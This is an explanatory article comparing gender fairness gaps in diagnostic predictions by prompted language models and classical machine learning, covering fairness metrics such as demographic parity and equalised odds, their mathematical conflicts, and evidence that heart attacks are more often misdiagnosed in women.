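# Gender fairness gaps in diagnostic predictions by language models and classical machine learning

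## How do classical models and prompted language models screen for disease?

A gender fairness gap in a diagnostic model is a difference between women and men in how often the model makes errors or flags people as ill. For example, a program that screens for heart disease might miss a larger share of ill women than of ill men, or raise more false alarms among healthy men. Screening means testing people to decide who needs further examination, so a person the program wrongly clears may never get that examination.

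A classical model learns to predict disease from a table of past patients with known diagnoses. The usual choices are random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. A prompted language model is a general text model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, that receives a patient's data as text along with a request for a prediction. It is not retrained for the task.

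### A patient as a row of numbers

The same patient record can be given to both kinds of model. *XAI4LLM* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 54-year-old man with chest pain that does not fit heart disease, a resting blood pressure of 150 mm Hg and a cholesterol level of 223 mg/dl. In a table, his row begins 54, 1, 3, 150, 223.

Those numbers are codes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), a public collection of records from Cleveland, Long Beach, Hungary and Switzerland. It codes chest pain in four types: 1 is typical angina (the classic pain of narrowed heart arteries), 2 is atypical angina, 3 is non-anginal pain and 4 is asymptomatic. A model has to predict the result of an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. A patient counts as ill if a major vessel has lost more than half its diameter.

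The 1 in second place is the man's sex. The UCI documentation defines the field as 1 for male and 0 for female but does not record whether the hospitals took it from identity papers, a clinician's impression or the patient's own answer. Nazary and colleagues analyse this column under the heading of gender bias, and the Bangladeshi kidney data used in *LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) has a similar column named "Gender". Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, while gender refers to social identity and the roles that go with it. A single male/female column cannot separate them. If heart disease looks different in the women's rows, the cause may be biological or may be which women doctors sent for an angiogram, and the column cannot show which. Transgender and intersex patients also cannot be identified from it.

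### How a forest and a boosted model reach a risk

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the columns. It might test whether the chest pain is type 4, then whether cholesterol exceeds 240, then whether the patient is over 60. Each path ends in a "leaf", which holds the past patients who had the same results on those tests. If four of the ten patients in the 54-year-old's leaf were ill, his estimated risk is 0.4. The training algorithm chooses the tests by trying many columns and cut-offs and keeping those that best separate ill patients from healthy ones. A single tree can change considerably when a few rows of the training data change.

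Random forests, which the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001, deal with this by averaging the predictions of many trees. For each tree, the algorithm draws a new random sample of the training patients, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. At each branch, it considers only a few randomly chosen columns. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and averaging cancels out part of the error. If four trees give the man risks of 0.30, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.35, the forest's prediction is their average, 0.40. Real forests are larger. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, tried 100, 200 and 300 trees on a set of 1,190 heart patients.

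Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that remain. Training begins with the same score for everybody. If half the training patients are ill, everyone starts at a risk of 0.5, which makes the error +0.5 for an ill patient (the risk was too low) and −0.5 for a healthy one. A small tree then learns to predict those errors from the columns, and the algorithm adds a fraction of its output, say a tenth, to the running score:

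new score = old score + 0.1 × output of the new tree

The errors shrink, another tree learns to predict what is left of them, and so on for perhaps several hundred rounds. A last formula converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 corresponds to a risk of 0.5. If the trees' corrections for the 54-year-old add up to −0.4, his risk is 0.40, the same as in the forest. XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM are widely used versions of the method.

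The program flags a patient whose predicted risk is above a threshold, which someone has to set. The man with a risk of 0.40 would be sent for further tests if the threshold were 0.3, but sent home if it were 0.5. Many programs use 0.5 by default, though nothing about heart disease makes it the right threshold. A lower threshold flags more people who are ill, but also more who are healthy.

### The same patient in a prompt

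A language model needs text, so a researcher must first turn the row into words. In *TabLLM*, Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022) tested nine ways to do this. The simplest is a list of column names and values, and the next simplest is a series of short sentences like "The age is 42." Nazary and colleagues described heart patients in both lists and prose. Their list for the 54-year-old begins "Age: 54, Sex: 1.0, CP: 3.0", and the prose version begins "A 54-year-old male presenting with non-anginal pain".

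A list of a patient's values is exact, but the language model has to work out what a "CP" (chest pain type) of 3 means. A prose note can explain the value, but the explanation may be wrong. Maliha and Kabir used a language model to turn patient records into clinical notes, and the sample they printed describes a 48-year-old woman's type 4 chest pain as typical angina. In the UCI code list, type 4 means asymptomatic. If their dataset uses the same codes, the note wrongly gave her a classic symptom of heart disease.

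Around the record goes the rest of the prompt. Kabir and Munira's template opens with the task (decide from the patient's characteristics whether he or she has chronic kidney disease), describes the input, and then demands "exactly one token: 0 or 1" with no explanation. A token is a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which language models read and write. In zero-shot prompting the patient's record follows directly. In few-shot prompting a handful of other patients come first, each with the correct answer, and the model has to continue the pattern. The examples only sit in the prompt and leave the model's internal weights as they were. (Hegselmann and colleagues use "few-shot" differently, for a method that does adjust the weights on a few labelled patients.)

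Small changes in how a prompt is written can greatly affect a language model's accuracy. Kabir and Munira gave the open model Mistral-7B the same list of kidney risk factors in two layouts, both without examples. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ill people flagged and the share of healthy people cleared. Mistral scored 0.77 with a plain instruction and 0.50, the same as guessing, with a prompt that imitated a chat.

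The two approaches draw on different knowledge. A classical model learns only from its training table, which is usually local, and *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) puts the usual requirement at hundreds or thousands of patients. A language model can use what it absorbed about heart disease in pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) tested a large collection of medical and other datasets and found that zero-shot prompting did about as well as a specialised table model with up to 16 labelled examples on fairly simple datasets, but lost this advantage on complex ones. In *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o with a carefully built prompt predicted hospital deaths better than every conventional model trained on ten patients,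 but the best conventional models were ahead when trained on the complete data. Adding examples to the prompt does not reliably help language models catch up. In Kabir and Munira's tests, the classical models generally improved as their training sets grew from 4 to 32 patients, while the language models often did not.

### From a reply to a risk score

A language model's output has to be converted into a yes or a no. When GPT-3.5 answered at length, Nazary and colleagues searched the reply for 30 keywords. If that didn't settle the answer, they used a sentiment analysis tool, which rates the tone of a text as positive or negative and is a crude way to read a diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues entered a risk of 0.5 wherever a model failed to give a prediction.

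A yes-or-no answer gives researchers no threshold to adjust, so some studies use the model's token probabilities instead. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Kabir and Munira took the probabilities of "0" and "1" and rescaled them to sum to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.30 and "0" has 0.45, the score is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, and researchers can apply a threshold to it just as they do to the forest's output.

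Token probabilities are often unavailable. In July 2025, Microsoft listed them among the features not supported by OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Developers in a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that most of the GPT-5 series didn't provide them either, although one developer got some from GPT-5.1.

Access to a model's confidence does not guarantee a useful score either. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b predict which of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Its confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1 when it answered immediately, but never fell below 0.9998 when it wrote out its reasoning first. In 71.7% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict that the answer token repeated. Scores bunched so closely at the extremes cannot sensibly rank patients by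 risk. Jang and colleagues got a coarser score by sampling ten replies per patient and counting how many predicted death.

Researchers can also ask a language model to state a probability. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 give a probability with each prediction. These probabilities matched the actual frequencies poorly, while those from gradient boosting matched almost perfectly.

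### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

With either kind of model, each screening result falls into one of four categories. A true positive is an ill person the model flags, and a false negative is an ill person it misses. A false positive is a healthy person it flags, and a true negative is a healthy person it clears. Maliha and Kabir tested Gemini on 30 heart patients, and their published percentages imply the following counts.

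| | Zero-shot | 15 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 14 | 10 |
| False negatives | 1 | 5 |
| False positives | 11 | 1 |
| True negatives | 4 | 14 |
| True-positive rate (sensitivity, recall): share of ill people flagged | 14/15 = 93% | 10/15 = 67% |
| False-negative rate: share of ill people missed | 1/15 = 7% | 5/15 = 33% |
| False-positive rate: share of healthy people flagged | 11/15 = 73% | 1/15 = 7% |
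| Positive predictive value (precision): share of flagged people who are ill | 14/25 = 56% | 10/11 = 91% |
| Selection rate: share of everyone flagged | 25/30 = 83% | 11/30 = 37% |
| Accuracy: share of everyone classified correctly | 18/30 = 60% | 24/30 = 80% |

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points, but the number of missed patients rose from one to five. The exact percentages are not very reliable because the test included only 15 ill people, so each missed patient lowers the true-positive rate by almost seven points.

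Prevalence is the share of a group that has the disease. When it is very low, accuracy can be close to meaningless. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (2026) concerns patients who return to hospital and need admission after being discharged from an emergency visit. Only 1–2% of discharged patients do, so a model that flagged nobody would be right at least 98% of the time. Prevalence also differs between the sexes. In the heart data of Nazary and colleagues, 63% of the men and 28% of the women were ill. A model that flagged 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both sexes would have the same error rates for each, but its positive predictive value would be 87% for those men and 61% for those women.

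Unlike the rates in the table, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a model gives a random ill person a higher risk than a random healthy one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Models with equally good AUROCs can miss very different numbers of patients. When Kabir and Munira raised the number of examples in the prompt from four to eight, the AUROC of the language model Qwen-3 rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, but the average share of ill people it missed jumped from 13% to 49%. The model ranked people as well as before, but its scores for many ill people had fallen below the threshold.

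Researchers disagree about whether prompted language models have smaller fairness gaps between women and men than random forests and gradient boosting do on the same patients. Zhu and colleagues report that the best zero-shot models were generally fairer than many conventional ones. Brown and colleagues found GPT-4 the fairest model they tested, but its AUROC was only 0.63 and 0.60 on two hospital tasks where gradient boosting reached 0.85 and 0.89. Such results may reflect fairer prediction, but weak models, shifted thresholds and very small samples might produce the same small gaps.

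## How are demographic parity and equalised odds defined and measured?

Demographic parity and equalised odds are two possible conditions for a fair model. Under demographic parity, the model flags the same share of women as of men. Under equalised odds, it flags the same share of ill women as of ill men, and the same share of healthy women as of healthy men. A fairness gap measures how far a model falls short of one of these conditions. When a disease is more common in one sex, a model can meet one condition and badly fail the other.

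### The two conditions in probability notation

Both conditions need only a few facts about each patient. Y is the true diagnosis (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 for flagged, 0 for cleared) and A is the patient's sex. The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) is the probability that the model flags a patient, given that the patient is a woman. That is the women's selection rate. Demographic parity means that

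P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

*Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness* (Sun, Bhave and colleagues, 2022) traces demographic parity to the federal four-fifths rule in American anti-discrimination law. Under this rule, if the selection rate for one sex, race or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

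Equalised odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They require the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute (here, sex) once the true outcome is known. For a yes-or-no diagnosis this amounts to two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 0)

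The first equation makes the true-positive rates equal, and the second makes the false-positive rates equal. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only the first. In lending, their main example, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one regardless of group. In screening, it means that ill women and ill men have the same chance of being detected.

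Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as a replacement for demographic parity, in which they saw two flaws. In screening, the first flaw would mean that a model could identify ill men accurately and select women almost at random, yet still satisfy parity if it selected the same share of each sex. They note that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. The second flaw is that a perfect model violates parity whenever the disease is more common in one sex. In the heart data of Nazary and colleagues, a model whose predictions always matched the angiogram would have a parity gap of 35 percentage points, the difference in prevalence between men and women. It would still satisfy equalised odds, as any perfect model does.

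Both conditions can be measured from the prediction, the true outcome and the group alone, without knowing how the model works. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". Researchers can therefore use them to compare random forests with commercial language models whose internal workings are secret. However, a gap alone cannot show why a model makes its errors, since two models with identical error tables may have made those errors for very different reasons.

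### The gap measures and their names

Researchers usually measure a condition by the difference between women's and men's rates. The table below gives every difference as an absolute value, and 0 means no gap. TPR, FPR and PPV stand for true-positive rate, false-positive rate and positive predictive value.

| Measure | Calculation | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | selection rate of men − selection rate of women | statistical parity difference (SPD), demographic parity difference (DPD) |
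| Demographic parity ratio | lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate | disparate impact ratio |
| Equal opportunity gap | TPR of men − TPR of women | equal opportunity difference (EOD), false-negative rate gap |
| False-positive rate gap | FPR of men − FPR of women | predictive equality difference |
| Equalised odds gap | the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap | equalised odds difference (also EOD) |
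| Average absolute odds difference | ½ × (TPR gap + FPR gap) | AAOD, average odds difference (AOD) |
| Predictive parity gap | PPV of men − PPV of women | predictive rate parity difference |
| Accuracy gap | accuracy for men − accuracy for women | |

The abbreviation EOD has two meanings in this literature. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for equal opportunity difference, the gap in true-positive rates alone, while other papers use it for equalised odds difference. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of ill men and 78% of ill women, and raises false alarms for 30% of healthy men and 10% of healthy women. Its equal opportunity difference is 0.02, but its equalised odds difference, the larger of the two gaps, is 0.20, so confusing them would produce a tenfold error. The average absolute odds difference, their mean, is 0.11.

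Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, add another meaning by listing equalised odds as "same AUROC". That is a different condition, because two groups can have the same AUROC but very different error rates at the threshold a clinic uses.

Demographic parity has more names than equalised odds but is less ambiguous. It is also called statistical parity, and Sun and colleagues translate it for epidemiologists as equal predicted prevalence. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2021) calls it "equal outcomes", which can be confusing in medicine because an outcome usually means what happened to the patient's health. Many papers also group the criteria into families. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) lists independence, separation and sufficiency. Demographic parity belongs to independence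 and equalised odds to separation. Sufficiency covers criteria that start from the prediction, such as whether flagged women are as likely to be ill as flagged men.

The sign of a difference can be informative, but there is no standard order of subtraction. Brown and colleagues subtract the minority group's selection rate from the majority's and read a positive result as favouring the majority. That reading assumes that being flagged benefits the patient, but a healthy person who is flagged may have an unnecessary angiogram. Brown and colleagues also report absolute values, as do Li and colleagues. Dropping the sign before averaging can change the average odds difference substantially. If the true-positive rate is 10 percentage points higher in men and the false-positive rate is 10 points higher in women, the signed gaps average zero, but the absolute gaps average 0.10.

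The equal opportunity difference also depends on which answer a study codes as 1. Li and colleagues reserve 1 for the favourable label, such as a high income or a repaid loan. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024) points out that in health care the favourable label depends on the context. If a study coded "healthy" as 1, its equal opportunity difference would be the gap between the shares of healthy women and healthy men correctly cleared, which is equal in size to the gap in false alarms. The study could then report perfect equal opportunity while missing far more ill women than ill men. The demographic parity gap and the average absolute odds difference would be the same under either coding.

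The ratio between two groups' rates can also give a very different impression from the difference. If a model flags 2% of men and 1% of women, the parity gap is only 0.01, but the ratio is 0.5, far below four-fifths. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the ratio for income and credit predictions, with values near 1 meaning near-parity. For errors, the ratio depends on whether it compares true-positive or false-negative rates. True-positive rates of 95% and 90% have a ratio of 0.95, which is close to parity, but the model misses 5% of positive cases in one group and 10% in the other, twice the rate. The difference is 5 percentage points either way. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, reports the false-negative form so that the quantity being equalised is the harm itself.

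The comparison group and the denominator also need checking. Hoche and colleagues compare each group with the rest of the patients, but mention comparison with the entire population as an alternative. With equal numbers of men and women, using the entire population halves the gap, because each sex makes up half of the population it is compared with. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes false positives as a fraction of the whole racial group, whereas the standard false-positive rate divides by the healthy people only. Taken literally, this definition would produce a gap between groups with identical error rates if one had a higher proportion of healthy people.

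Some published figures do not match any of these definitions of a gender gap. Brown and colleagues report each measure summed over race, age and sex, so their totals do not show how much of the unfairness is between women and men. Nazary and colleagues report sex separately, but only the gaps in true-positive rate, positive predictive value and accuracy. Their fairness analysis therefore includes neither a demographic parity gap nor an equalised odds gap, which would also require the false-positive rates.

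### Why the conditions conflict when prevalence differs

A short calculation connects the two conditions. Everyone the model flags is either ill or healthy. The ill make up a share of the group equal to the prevalence, and the model flags a fraction of them equal to the true-positive rate. The healthy make up the remaining share, and the model flags a fraction of them equal to the false-positive rate. Adding the two parts gives

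selection rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

which can also be written as

selection rate = FPR + prevalence × (TPR − FPR)

Now suppose equalised odds holds, so that TPR and FPR are the same for both sexes. Subtracting the women's selection rate from the men's removes the first term, and what remains is

parity gap = (prevalence in men − prevalence in women) × (TPR − FPR)

The parity gap is zero only if the disease is equally common in both sexes or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the model flags ill and healthy people equally often, so its flags are useless. For a given difference in prevalence, a better model has a larger parity gap. If the disease is 20 percentage points more common in men, the gap grows from 0 for guessing to 0.20 for a perfect model. A language model can therefore look fairer than gradient boosting by this measure only because it predicts worse.

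In an example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 30% of the men and 10% of the women have the disease. In both sexes, the model detects 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 300 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Ill and missed | 60 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Healthy and cleared | 630 | 810 |
| Selection rate | 310/1,000 = 0.31 | 170/1,000 = 0.17 |
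| True-positive rate | 240/300 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 70/700 = 0.10 | 90/900 = 0.10 |
| Positive predictive value | 240/310 = 0.77 | 80/170 = 0.47 |

The equalised odds gap is 0. The parity gap is 0.31 − 0.17 = 0.14, which matches the formula's result of 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.10). The parity ratio is 0.55, well below the 0.80 minimum under the four-fifths rule.

To achieve demographic parity, the hospital could flag another 140 women, for a total of 310. If the model still caught only the same 80 ill women, all 140 extra flags would be false alarms, and the false-positive rate for women would rise from 10% to 26%. Lowering the threshold for women would probably catch some of the 20 missed cases, but even if it caught all of them, 120 of the extra flags would go to healthy women.

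The other option is to flag 140 fewer men. In the worst case, all 140 would be ill, so missed cases among men would rise from 60 to 200 and the model would catch only a third of ill men. In the best case, the hospital would remove all 70 false alarms first and miss only 70 more ill men, but the model flagged those healthy men because it could not distinguish them from ill ones. Removing men from the list at random would add about 108 missed cases.

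When the error rates also differ between the sexes, the parity gap mixes several things together:

parity gap = (prevalence in men − prevalence in women) × (women's TPR − women's FPR) + prevalence in men × (men's TPR − women's TPR) + (1 − prevalence in men) × (men's FPR − women's FPR)

The two terms can cancel out. In the version of the example where the model detects only a third of ill men, the first term is +0.14 and the second is −0.14, so the parity gap is zero even though the equal opportunity gap is 47 percentage points. A reader who sees only the selection rates cannot tell this model from one that works equally well for two groups with equal need.

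### Equal error rates against equal predictive value

In the example, the model satisfies equalised odds, yet 77% of the men it flags are ill, compared with 47% of the women. Someone might reasonably call it unfair that a woman with a positive result is more likely to be healthy than ill. Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, to be equal for both sexes. It generally cannot hold alongside equal error rates.

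The proof came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when the rates differ like this, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have different error rates for the two groups.

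The argument starts from the formula for positive predictive value:

PPV = prevalence × TPR / (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

Solving for the false-positive rate gives Chouldechova's equation, in which FNR is the false-negative rate, or 1 − TPR:

FPR = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first fraction on the right-hand side can differ between them. Groups with different prevalences must then have different false-positive rates. The only useful exception is a model that produces no false positives, because its PPV is 1 and the right-hand side is zero for both groups.

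In the screening example, raising the women's predictive value to the men's 0.77 while still catching 80% of ill women would mean cutting the women's false-positive rate from 10% to 2.6%, or from 90 false alarms to about 23 among the 900 healthy women. The men's rate would stay at 10%, so this would create an equalised odds gap of more than 7 percentage points. If the women's false-positive rate also stayed at 10%, the model would have to catch 309% of ill women, which is impossible. When a study reports prevalence, predictive value and true-positive rate for each sex, readers can use the same equation to calculate the false-positive rates it left out.

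Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for predicted risks, before anyone applies a threshold. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or prediction is perfect. Calibration within groups means that about 30% of the women given a risk of 30% are ill, and likewise for men. Balance for the positive class means that ill women and ill men receive the same average risk score. Balance for the negative class means the same for healthy women and healthy men. The last two conditions are versions of equalised odds for scores.

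The core of their proof takes only a few lines. If a model is calibrated, the risks it gives to a group add up to the number of ill people in that group. Call the average score of healthy people x and the average score of ill people y. The balance conditions make x and y the same for both sexes. For the 1,000 men, 300 of them ill, the scores must satisfy

700x + 300y = 300

and for the 1,000 women, 100 of them ill,

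900x + 100y = 100

The two equations describe straight lines that cross only at x = 0 and y = 1. At that point, every healthy person gets a risk of zero and every ill person gets a risk of one, which is perfect prediction. If prevalence were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can be nearly met only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies whether the scores come from a random forest, a language model or a doctor's estimate.

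Calibrated risk scores can still differ widely between ill men and ill women. Suppose the screening program gave everyone a calibrated risk based only on sex and on whether the model flagged them. Flagged men would get 0.77 and flagged women 0.47, while unflagged men would get 0.09 and unflagged women 0.02. The average risk would then be 0.64 for ill men and 0.38 for ill women. If a clinic examined everyone with a risk above 0.5, it would examine 310 men and no women, so it would miss all 100 ill women even though the scores were calibrated.

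Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give a milder medical example with outcome rates of 20% and 30%. If a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) in both groups, a positive result means a 50% chance of the outcome in the first group and about 63% in the second. Making test results mean the same in both groups would require a false-positive rate of about 39% in the second group, almost double the 20% in the first. *KAISEN* found the conflict in simulated patients. The adjustment that improved calibration did not reliably reduce unfairness, and a single combined fairness score would have hidden this. Paulus and Kent conclude that choosing between the criteria involves a value judgement.

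### Does demographic parity belong in medicine?

Most of the medical literature rejects demographic parity as a goal for diagnosis when the disease is more common in one group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) gives the example of breast cancer, which few men get. A program that flagged men and women at the same rate would have to flag many healthy men or miss many women with the disease. Sun and colleagues mention autoimmune disorders, many of which are more common in women for biological reasons. Parity also does not necessarily help a disadvantaged group. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) describes a dataset in which a larger proportion of black patients have kidney failure because of unequal access to care. Equalising the predictions could reduce the number of black patients the model flags, although they have the greater need.

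Paulus and Kent make the more basic argument that the fairness criteria matter little when doctor and patient both want an accurate prediction. A patient deciding whether to have an invasive test, for example, could be harmed by a falsely high risk estimate. Lending is different because every applicant wants a better credit score, and Paulus and Kent call such predictions "polar". When doctor and patient share the aim of accuracy, they argue, the real danger is biased data that makes predictions worse for one group. Their argument counts against enforcing equalised odds as well as demographic parity. A gap in error rates is still a useful warning sign, though, because a model that misses many more ill women than ill men may well have learned from poor data on women.

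Demographic parity is easiest to defend when women and men have equal need. If prevalence and the model's error rates are the same for both sexes, the selection rates will match, so a persistent gap points to unequal errors. Sun and colleagues suggest that parity can suit settings where strict non-discrimination is desirable, such as identifying patients with common conditions for outpatient referral.

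Demographic parity can also be justified when researchers distrust the recorded diagnoses, because equalised odds is calculated as if those records were correct. If doctors have overlooked the disease in women, a model that overlooks it in the same women can appear to make no errors. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* therefore advises against error-rate criteria when the recorded outcome is prone to bias, and considers demographic parity important when a dataset has known historical biases. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it doesn't use the recorded diagnoses, but it also can't distinguish under-diagnosis from a real difference in disease. Researchers need outside evidence, such as a survey that examined everyone by the same method, before treating equal selection rates as the right target.

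Allocating scarce places is harder. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* uses kidney transplants to illustrate "equal allocation", with organs shared proportionally among patient groups. Paulus and Kent regard such decisions as polar, since many patients could benefit and each would like to rank high. Everyone on a transplant list needs a kidney, so the prevalence of need in the selection-rate formula is 100% in both groups, and demographic parity is the same as equal opportunity. Screening is different because most people tested are healthy. If the hospital in the example had only 300 appointments, parity would give 150 to men and 150 to women. Even with a perfect test, half of the 300 ill men would go without while 50 healthy women were examined. Dividing the appointments according to need would give 225 to men and 75 to women,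 so three-quarters of the ill people of each sex would be seen.

Some researchers measure the parity gap without treating zero as the goal. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* uses it to check whether models reproduce known differences in how common these disorders are among racial groups. This makes more sense than aiming for zero, but the selection-rate formula shows that a model with equal error rates across groups will usually understate the true difference. In the example, a 20-point difference in disease rates produces a 14-point difference in flag rates.

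Error rates are therefore a better basis for comparing diagnostic models. When a condition is more common in some groups, Hoche and colleagues recommend measures that prevalence does not affect, such as equal opportunity. *AI-Driven Healthcare* (2024), a review, suggests equal opportunity or equalised odds for diagnosing heart disease. The choice between the two depends on how much false alarms matter. The equalised odds gap gives the same weight to a 10-point difference in false alarms as to a 10-point difference in missed disease, which few doctors would accept for a dangerous but treatable illness. Equal opportunity ignores false alarms, and a model can satisfy it by flagging everybody. To address this, *KAISEN* recommends comparing the rates of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

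## Why does it matter if a test misses more ill women than ill men?

When a test misses an ill person, they usually go without treatment until the disease gets worse or a doctor thinks of it again. A healthy person flagged by the test has more tests, which are usually a nuisance but occasionally dangerous. If a test misses more ill women and raises more false alarms in men, the sexes suffer different harms, and which is worse off depends on the disease.

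Doctors and standard tests already miss some diseases more often in women and others more often in men. This affects how researchers judge models, because the diagnoses they treat as correct come from the same doctors and tests.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

A false negative delays treatment and can delay the next attempt at a diagnosis. A woman who hears that her heart is fine may ignore the next bout of pain, and her doctor may start looking for a cause elsewhere. A false positive normally leads to a second test that can correct the mistake, but a false negative often doesn't, so nobody discovers the error.

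False positives cost time, money and worry, and the confirmatory test may carry risks of its own. The expected harm per person in a group is a weighted sum of the two kinds of error:

expected harm = prevalence × FNR × cost of a missed case + (1 − prevalence) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The harm of a missed case is what the patient suffers because the test didn't find the disease. Comparing women with men requires only the ratio of this harm to the harm of a false alarm, so a false alarm can count as 1.

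Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are ill. The test misses more of the ill women but raises more false alarms among the healthy men.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| False alarms | 180 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Total harm if a missed case counts as 50 false alarms | 20 × 50 + 180 = 1,180 | 30 × 50 + 90 = 1,590 |
| Total harm if a missed case counts as 5 false alarms | 20 × 5 + 180 = 280 | 30 × 5 + 90 = 240 |

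The weights of 50 and 5 are illustrations. A high weight makes sense for a suspected heart attack, because a missed one can kill within hours and the next step after a positive result is often just another blood test. A low weight might suit a slow-growing lung tumour that doctors can confirm only with a needle biopsy, which sometimes makes the lung collapse. Women are worse off in the heart attack case and men in the tumour case, although the error rates are the same and the equalised odds gap is 10 percentage points in both. Women and men are equally badly off when a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because the women have 10 more missed cases and 90 fewer false alarms.

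The same costs determine where the threshold should be. Flagging a person does more good than harm when

risk × cost of a missed case > (1 − risk) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the test should flag anyone whose risk is above 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The common default of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

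### Heart attacks that doctors miss in women

The best-known evidence of unequal diagnosis comes from a national register. *Impact of initial hospital diagnosis on mortality for acute myocardial infarction* (Wu, Gale and Hall, 2018) covers 564,412 people whom hospitals in England and Wales discharged with a diagnosis of heart attack between 2004 and 2013. The first diagnosis had been different for 29.9% of them. The University of Leeds' press release about the research, *Heart attacks in women more likely to be missed*, reports that women were 59% more likely than men to get a wrong first diagnosis if they had a STEMI, in which the artery is completely blocked, and 41% more likely if they had an NSTEMI, in which the blockage is partial.

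These percentages from Wu and colleagues include not only missed heart attacks but also patients whose doctors recognised a heart attack but named the wrong type, and patients with chest pain of uncertain cause. Only 3.3% of STEMI patients and 17.9% of NSTEMI patients first received some other diagnosis.

That last group fared worst. After adjustment for other differences, their time to death was about a fifth shorter for STEMI and 14% shorter for NSTEMI. Only about half of the NSTEMI patients in the group received aspirin on arrival or saw a cardiologist. Patients whose doctors had written "chest pain of uncertain cause" did not die significantly sooner, perhaps because doctors who are unsure of the cause keep looking for it. Wu and colleagues estimate that correct first diagnoses might have prevented about 250 deaths a year. Misdiagnosis may not explain all of the excess deaths, since patients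 with confusing symptoms may also be sicker in ways the register does not record.

According to the University of Leeds, a wrong first diagnosis was associated with a roughly 70% higher risk of death within 30 days in both sexes. An error therefore seems to have been about as dangerous for men as for women, but women were more likely to be misdiagnosed at first.

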